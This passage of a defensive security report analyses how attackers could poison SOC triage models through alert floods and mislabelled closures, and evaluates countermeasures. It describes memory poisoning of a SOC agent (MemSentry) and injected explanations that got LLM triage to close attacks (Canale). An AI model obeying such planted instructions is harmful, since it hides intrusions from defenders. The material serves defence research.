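Other recent papers describe attacks that do not go through the analyst. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) studies an attacker who directly flips labels in the examples that a detector stores for future training. The corruption can carry forward through every later update. *MemSentry* (2026) gives an invented example in which an attacker tells a SOC agent to remember that an address is part of an approved test and to suppress its alerts.

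An absence of incidents is weak evidence that the attack doesn't happen, because a SOC would have great difficulty recognising one. Suppose an intruder guesses a password months after a flood on the login rule, and the SOC later discovers the break-in because stolen files appear online. An investigator finds that the rule fired and that the triage model closed the alert. To show feedback poisoning, the investigator would still have to establish three things:

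1. **The old closures changed the score.** This requires running the alert through the model with and without those labels. The SOC would need the version of the model that was live that day and its training data, which a vendor may hold or may already have replaced. If the tool counts only the past 30 days, the relevant closures may have left the calculation before anybody starts looking.
2. **Somebody caused the earlier alerts on purpose.** The closures say "false positive", so nobody is likely to have kept detailed evidence about who was behind them. A misconfigured program can produce the same alerts.
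3. **The same attacker was behind both.** The flood and the break-in may come from different addresses, months apart. A match between them could also be a coincidence, since many attackers guess passwords.

The investigator has little reason to check whether an attacker encouraged an exception, because the usual explanation, that a noisy rule caused a real alert to be missed, fits all the visible facts and suggests a reasonable remedy. Such an exception would also be hard to pick out among the many that, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet*, accumulate in collections of detection rules.

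If the attack works completely, the SOC may never discover the break-in. Investigators see only the cases in which something else went wrong for the attacker.

Google was in a much better position to notice the Gmail campaigns than a single SOC would be to notice a similar attack. Google could see reports from a vast number of accounts in one place, and many of those reports marked obvious spam as legitimate. A SOC sees only its own queue, and the misleading labels come from its own analysts.

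If each successful attack independently had a 2% chance of leading to a published account, the probability that none of 50 attacks was published would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. For 200 attacks, it would be about 2%. The publication rate is a guess, but unless it is far too high, the lack of known cases makes hundreds of successful attacks unlikely, though there could still have been dozens.

There may also have been no such attacks. An attacker who can't see the alert queue would spend weeks generating noise without knowing whether it had worked, whereas spammers could send themselves a test message to see whether Gmail's filter had changed. A stolen password is also a quicker way past the login rule.

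## Limiting what a flood can teach

A SOC can defend against feedback poisoning without knowing whether anyone has tried it, because most of the defences also reduce ordinary mistakes. Different defences apply when alerts arrive, when analysts close them, when engineers retrain the model, and when software closes alerts automatically. Researchers have tested several of these defences for other purposes, but apparently never on a triage model trained on closures from a flooded SOC.

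### Grouping and ranking alerts as they arrive

If four hundred login alerts from one address reach the analyst as one case, the analyst makes one decision and the tool can record one label. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale's simulation study, groups all alerts about the same account, machine or other entity within 24 hours into a "dossier". In three simulated worlds, this turned about 162 alerts a day into 112 dossiers, a 31% reduction. Merging related dossiers into larger incidents would have reduced the number further, but Canale did not build that step.

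With grouping, a day's noise from one address would count as one closure in the counting model, where 46 harmless closures hide a pattern. If the tool keeps 30 days of history, an attacker with one address can add at most 30 closures, which leaves the estimate at 1/35, or 2.9%, above the 2% threshold for automatic closure. Grouping therefore slows an attacker down, but one who uses a second machine with its own address can add 60 closures, which lowers the estimate to 1.5% and removes the pattern from the queue.

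Grouping alerts can also hide a real attack. If 1,260 login alerts become one case and one of them involved a successful login, an analyst who carelessly marks the case as a false positive dismisses that alert too. The software could start a new case whenever an alert differs in an important way, but its designers would have to know in advance which differences are important.

Risk-based alerting ranks alerts instead of merging them. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be ordinary, but all three on one machine within a day suggest malware. The method is popular among users of Splunk, a SIEM, and some of them report far fewer false alarms. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested it systematically for what they believe is the first time. They gave each alert a score between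 0 and 1, a weighted average of five simple measures:

| An alert scores higher if | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Many different rules fire on the same machine within about an hour | 44% |
| Many alerts of any kind concern the same machine within about a minute | 24% |
| Its detection rule has a high severity level | 12% |
| Alerts of its type have been rare over about a day | 10% |
| Alerts of its type do not recur at regular intervals | 10% |

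The researchers used eight sets of alerts from five environments. They scored each set with weights averaged from the other seven, to avoid testing the weights on the same alerts used to fit them. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity.

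The difference is clearer for a SOC that can read only a tenth of its alerts. In one set, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true, and the top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them. Sorting by severity would have put about 29 there. In another set, 51 of 1,819 alerts were true, and the top tenth contained 50 of them, compared with about 8 if sorted by severity. However, all the attacks were simulated, and only one of the five environments had real users.

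The method has no learning phase, so analysts' closures don't affect the score, even when made in bulk. The longest window is one day, so a flood that ended a week before the real attack has no effect either. Noise on the day of the attack could make a type of alert look common and regular, but those two measures together make up only 0.2 of the score. Uetz and colleagues found that leaving both out changed the results only slightly, so a SOC worried about floods could leave them out.

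An attacker who knows about the ranking could also leave long gaps between the steps of an attack, so that few alerts fall within the same hour. A single step often sets off several rules, though, which makes this harder. Or they could stage a loud attack on a web server while moving quietly through the network. Uetz and colleagues answer that such a decoy works equally well without risk-based alerting. That is doubtful for a SOC where analysts read alerts in order of arrival, because they eventually reach the quiet alert. Under risk-based ranking, the attacker can keep adding decoys that rank above it, since the two most heavily weighted measures increase with the number and variety of alerts.

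The ranking also takes time to finalize because it uses alerts from before and after the one it is scoring. The one-hour measure is not final until 30 minutes after the alert. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75. They call this manageable, but 0.75 is barely better than sorting by severity. A SOC could use a provisional score and update it later. The ranking needs little computing power, since one processor thread on a desktop computer handled 413 alerts a second.

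Uetz and colleagues did not measure whether analysts who use the ranking become less tired or miss fewer attacks. Analysts can also still close the lowest-ranked alerts in bulk as false positives, which gives a triage model that learns from dispositions the same bad labels it would get without ranking. Attention management, which hides some alerts so that analysts can finish others, has the same weakness unless the hidden alerts remain unlabelled.

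### Recording unread closures as unread

The simplest change at closure is to add a separate code for "closed without investigation", which the triage model ignores. Analysts can then clear a flooded queue as quickly as before without labelling the alerts harmless. Sentinel's "Undetermined" classification could already serve this purpose. Software could also make such a code the default for bulk closures, so that marking four hundred alerts as "false positive" takes an extra step.

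Ignoring these closures has the side effect of making a model overestimate how many alerts are real. Suppose one rule produces 1,000 alerts. Analysts investigate the 200 most suspicious and find ten attacks, then close the other 800 unread, including one attack. A model trained only on the investigated alerts will estimate that 5% of the rule's alerts are real, when the true share is 1.1%. It will therefore send analysts more alerts than necessary. This is safer than sending too few, but it adds work for a team that was already closing alerts unread because it had too many.

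A compromise is to count every closure but to weight it by the evidence that the analyst examined. If the 46 closures in the counting model count one tenth each, they add 4.6 to the total instead of 46, and the estimate stays at 1/9.6, or about 10%. The following rules all start from the same 20% estimate:

| How the tool counts harmless closures | Estimate after 46 | Estimate after 400 | Closures needed to fall below 2% |
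|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts as one | 1.96% | 0.25% | 46 |
| Each unread closure counts as one tenth | 10.4% | 2.2% | 451 |
| The *n*th closure from one source counts as 1/*n* | 10.6% | 8.6% | More than 10^19 |
| A bulk closure counts as one, whatever its size | 16.7% | 16.7% | 46 separate actions |
| Unread closures do not count | 20% | 20% | No number is enough |

A fixed weight of one tenth makes the attacker trigger about ten times as many alerts, which is little obstacle when software can produce hundreds in seconds. Reducing the weight with each repetition works far better against a single source, but an attacker with many addresses or accounts can start again with each one. Both rules also slow down learning about patterns that really are harmless. A harmless pattern that produces 60 alerts a day would fall below 2% on its first day if every closure counted fully, but only on the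 eighth if each counted one tenth.

The SOC also has to decide what counts as evidence. An analyst's searches could count, though a search that finds nothing may not justify much confidence. Tsegai and colleagues tested five designs of AI agent on the same 1,247 alerts. After investigations in which no search returned a record, the agents correctly dismissed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly dismissed 211 attack alerts, so about 18% of these dismissals were wrong. Attacks also accounted for 18% of all the alerts in the test, so an agent that dismissed an alert after finding nothing was about as likely to be wrong as if it had dismissed one at random.

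This suggests that a label should be weighted by the records the analyst found, not by the number of searches. The rule would be unfair to an experienced analyst who needs only one decisive fact, such as a "404" error from the web server. It also gives no protection when the analyst investigates thoroughly and correctly finds no damage. An attacker who imitates ordinary activity well enough would get labels with full weight.

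The speed at which feedback takes effect also matters. Bursztein advises against letting feedback that people file to get other people's content removed trigger penalties directly. He recommends first checking whether the feedback is authentic and combining it with other signals. The same advice would suit feedback that lowers an alert's score. In the Sophos model, a closure can affect live scores within five minutes. A one-day delay would give a supervisor time to undo a mistaken bulk closure, but the model would also take a day longer to adjust its scores when an address had become harmless.

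### Checks before a model update

In the post that reports the spam campaigns against Gmail, Bursztein recommends three measures against attempts to skew a model. He gives no figures for how well they worked at Google.

The first limit is a cap on the share of training data that any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. In Gmail, the suspicious source is the person who files the report, but in a SOC that person is the organisation's own analyst, so capping each analyst's labels would mostly discard honest work. The cap should instead apply to whatever caused the alerts, such as an address, an account or a machine. It should also apply to each rule separately, because four hundred labels are a negligible part of a million but could be most of the labels ever produced for a rule that rarely fires.

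The quiet rule had four real attacks among 40 alerts, and 400 added harmless alerts lowered the share of real attacks from 10% to 0.9%. If all 400 come from one address, and no address may supply more than a fifth of a rule's labels, only ten of them count and the share is 4/50, or 8%. But an attacker who spreads the same alerts over 40 addresses, ten from each, stays under the cap and gets the full effect. The cap also makes the model slow to learn about a single misconfigured server that really does cause most of a rule's alerts.

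Bursztein's second measure is to compare the new model with the old one before release. Engineers can run both on the same traffic while only the old model's decisions take effect, try the new one on a fraction of the traffic, or replay past data. For a triage model, the comparison needs to list, by rule, the alerts that the old model would show to analysts and the new one would close. A change that affects every alert from one rule can be hard to see in the overall figures. If a rule produces 15 of a company's 3,000 daily alerts and the new model closes all 15 instead of showing them, only 0.5% of all verdicts change.

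A slow attack could pass this comparison many times. If a steady stream of noise lowers a pattern's score by a fifth at each update, the score falls from 20% to below 2% after 11 updates, though no single drop looks dramatic. Engineers could also compare each new model with one from six months earlier. This would produce a longer list, most of it probably due to legitimate changes, and someone who knows the rules would have to review it.

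The third measure is a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of attacks and normal cases that the model must classify correctly before release. A SOC could build one from red-team exercises and confirmed incidents, including attacks that trigger each important rule. The verdicts must not come from recently closed alerts, because a flood would then corrupt the test along with the training data.

Canale tried a similar check, designed to run every night on simulated attacks. A detector fails if any of its main measures is more than three standard deviations worse than its average over ten reference worlds. All the detectors passed on a new world, as they should have, but Canale reports no trial with a deliberately damaged detector. The tolerance may be too loose to catch poisoning. One detector found 76% of attacks on average, with a stated spread of four percentage points. If that spread is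 the standard deviation, the detector could drop to 64% and still pass. If all 26 attack types were equally common, missing every attack of one type would lower the figure by no more than about four points. A separate pass mark for each type would catch that, but it would need many more test attacks.

A fixed set also reveals little about attacks that nobody thought to include. The complete system that Canale recommends found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types that existed when Canale tuned its rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types Canale wrote afterwards. A test using only the older types would have made the system look far better than it was. Likewise, if a flood has taught the model to treat a marker, such as an unfamiliar login program, as a sign of safety, the test will show this only if one of its attacks uses that marker.

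### Second reviews, samples and planted attacks

In a blind re-review, a second analyst judges a closed alert without seeing the first verdict or how colleagues closed similar alerts, so they can't simply copy a colleague's habit of dismissing that type of alert.

Experiments with language models give this idea some support. Two of the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested reviewed their own verdicts with their earlier reasoning still in view. One corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Separate investigations were more useful. The best single design missed 91 of 225 attack alerts (40.4%), but all five missed only 26 (11.6%). A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five flagged it would have missed only those 26, but it would also have sent 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts to analysts.

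These were five ways of organising the same model, not five people. Two analysts who learned the job from the same colleague may share more mistakes. Re-reviews also take as long as first reviews, so a SOC has time to re-review only a sample.

Random samples are poor at finding one hidden attack. Suppose analysts closed 1,500 alerts in a day, one of them from a real attack, and a reviewer re-examines 300 chosen at random. The sample has a 300/1,500, or 20%, chance of including the attack alert. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours, which is most of a working day for the team of ten analysts in the earlier example. To have a 95% chance of finding the attack, the team would have to review 1,425 of the 1,500 alerts. Finding no attack in the sample is only mildly reassuring, because even if 13 of the closed alerts came from attacks, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about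 5% of the time.

A ranked sample should find the attack more often than a random one. Uetz and colleagues found that the top tenth of their ranking contained about 98% of the true alerts in the two alert sets where true alerts made up the smallest share. Reviewing the top 150 of the 1,500 closures might therefore find the attack far more often than the 10% expected from a random 150. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because those results covered all alerts, and analysts may already have removed the most obvious attacks before closing the rest.

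Neither kind of sample reveals a set of harmless closures that an attacker has selected. A reviewer can recognise such a set only by looking at all of it, and should then be able to mark it as unsuitable for training without proving who caused it.

Planted attacks avoid the problem of unknown labels. The SOC or a red team runs a harmless imitation of an attack, or replays a recorded one, without telling the analysts on duty. Because the organisers know the correct label, they can measure the missed-attack rate directly. If the test enters before the triage model, the result covers alerts closed by software as well as those closed by people, so it can reveal a pattern that the model no longer passes to analysts.

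Measuring precisely how often the SOC misses attacks takes many tests. If it catches all of 20 planted attacks, its true missed-attack rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 3%, it would have to catch 99 out of 99. But one missed login attack is enough reason to examine how the model treats the login rule.

The tests also take analysts' time, and an analyst who believes one is real might disconnect a machine that the business needs. The organisers have to decide whether to include the results in the training data. In the counting model, each attack that analysts confirm raises the number of harmless closures an attacker needs by 49, so including planted attacks would make poisoning harder. Including them would also make real attacks look more common than they are, so the tool would send analysts more false alarms. A SOC could plant attacks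 on its quieter rules, where a modest flood has the most influence and the extra alerts add the least work.

### A fixed policy for automatic closure

It is more dangerous for software to close an alert wrongly than to rank it too low, because a closed alert may never reach an analyst. When Canale let language models judge every alert, the models closed all the alerts for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks.

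Canale then built a complete system that limits what the model may decide:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of the container that should isolate it, go straight to analysts.
2. Software combines the remaining signals into a risk score for each account or machine and passes part of that risk on to connected accounts and machines.
3. If the score is 0.9 or more, the alert goes to analysts without a model call.
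4. The model judges the other alerts, and can close one only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.9.

The detection software found 127 of the 209 attacks in three simulated worlds. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the verdict from Gemini 4, a Google model, and only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 erased none of the 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it erased four attacks in three new worlds that Canale generated after fixing the design. Even without those later failures, a result of zero losses in 25 attacks would have been compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%.

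The model itself was still not very reliable. It judged 395 alerts that contained evidence of an attack and closed 109 of them (28%). No attack disappeared in the first three worlds because each attack had at least one other alert that stayed open. This protection comes from the second step, which spreads the evidence of an attack over the accounts and machines it touches, and it doesn't cover an attack that sets off only one alert. Spreading the evidence also raises the average number of dossiers that analysts open for each detected attack from 2.2 to 4.3.

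The confidence requirement was less dependable. Removing the limits on what Gemini 4 could close lost four attacks and spared analysts 2.5 false positives a day. A small model Canale trained reported a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, so the requirement never stopped it, and it erased 15 of the 25 attacks. A poisoned model might be just as confident about the pattern it had learned to dismiss. A policy that relies on the model's own confidence is therefore a weak defence against poisoning, but one that relies on a separate risk score could still work.

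The separate score has its own weakness, because the software gives less weight to signals from rules that fire often. For example, two signals that each score 0.8, from rules that fire once a day, produce a combined risk of 0.93, and the alert goes straight to an analyst. If an attacker makes one of the rules fire seven times a day, the combined risk falls to 0.86, and the alert goes to the model instead. (Both figures ignore the decay of risk over time.) A SOC could prevent this by keeping the weights of its most important rules constant, but it would then receive more false alarms whenever one of those rules started firing often for an innocent reason.

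Canale also tested an attacker who writes plausible explanations into fields they control, such as a command line or the reason given for emergency access. The attacker learns only the verdict and can try again. When the smaller Gemini model judged every alert, the attacker got it to close 56% of the attacks it had not already closed, within eight attempts. The confidence and risk limits reduced that to 30%. Against the complete system with Gemini 4, the attacker tried to erase seven attacks and failed each time. In two of those cases the model closed the targeted alert, but there was another alert that the attacker could not write to, and it remained.

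These explanations influence one verdict at a time, and Canale did not test poisoned feedback. The simulation also favours the design in some respects. It logs every layer of a 200-person company, has almost complete information about who owns which machine, and contains about 49 attacks a day. On the real login records from Los Alamos, Canale's pipelines found intruder activity only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day.

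### Demanding stronger evidence for a dismissal

A SOC can require a better investigation before each closure instead of limiting which alerts a model may close. AIDA, the agent system that Tsegai and colleagues designed in October 2026, needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either positive evidence of a harmless cause or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case. It treats a search that finds nothing as a gap in the evidence.

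In AIDA, one agent collects records and proposes a verdict. A second agent challenges the verdict using the same records, but does not see the first agent's reasoning. A third decides or asks for another round of investigation. On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while the best of the five ordinary designs missed 40.4%. AIDA made an average of 4.8 tool calls, including searches, before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. The ordinary designs made about as many before dismissing an alert as before escalating one.

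AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, but that figure mostly reflects how many attack alerts the test contained. It sent them only about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. In a SOC with few attacks, the extra work for analysts could be much smaller. AIDA cost about $0.11 an alert with GPT-4.1, so investigating 3,000 alerts a day would cost about $330 daily.

The results do not clearly show which part of the design prevented missed attacks. The deciding agent overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all of them false alarms that it correctly dismissed. It never rescued an attack that the first agent had proposed to dismiss. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone missed four, the same number as the complete system. It raised five false alarms, compared with one for the complete system, but used less than a fifth as much text. The reduction in missed attacks may therefore come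 mainly from how the first agent gathers evidence and treats empty searches. The researchers did not test the stricter dismissal rule separately, and with GPT-4.1 the system never requested a second round.

In a second simulated scenario, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts. The first agent searched for one web address from a much larger scan and found only the original alert, and the other two agents accepted that record as sufficient. Because all three agents rely on the same searches, a second agent's review can't make up for evidence that those searches missed.

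Tsegai and colleagues did not test AIDA with poisoned feedback either. AIDA does not learn from a SOC's dispositions, so false-positive labels would not change its model. But its agents can look up how often an alert has fired, and an attacker's noise would appear in that history. In one example from the study, the first agent flagged an account's seven logins to a mail server in three minutes as a possible attack. The challenger identified a reconnecting mail program as another possible cause, and the system correctly closed the alert. If the login rule has fired four hundred times without any damage, an agent might treat that history as positive evidence of a harmless cause. To guard against this, the dismissal rule could require that somebody has identified what caused the earlier alerts. A SOC with poor records of its maintenance and testing would then have to send many more harmless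 alerts to its analysts.
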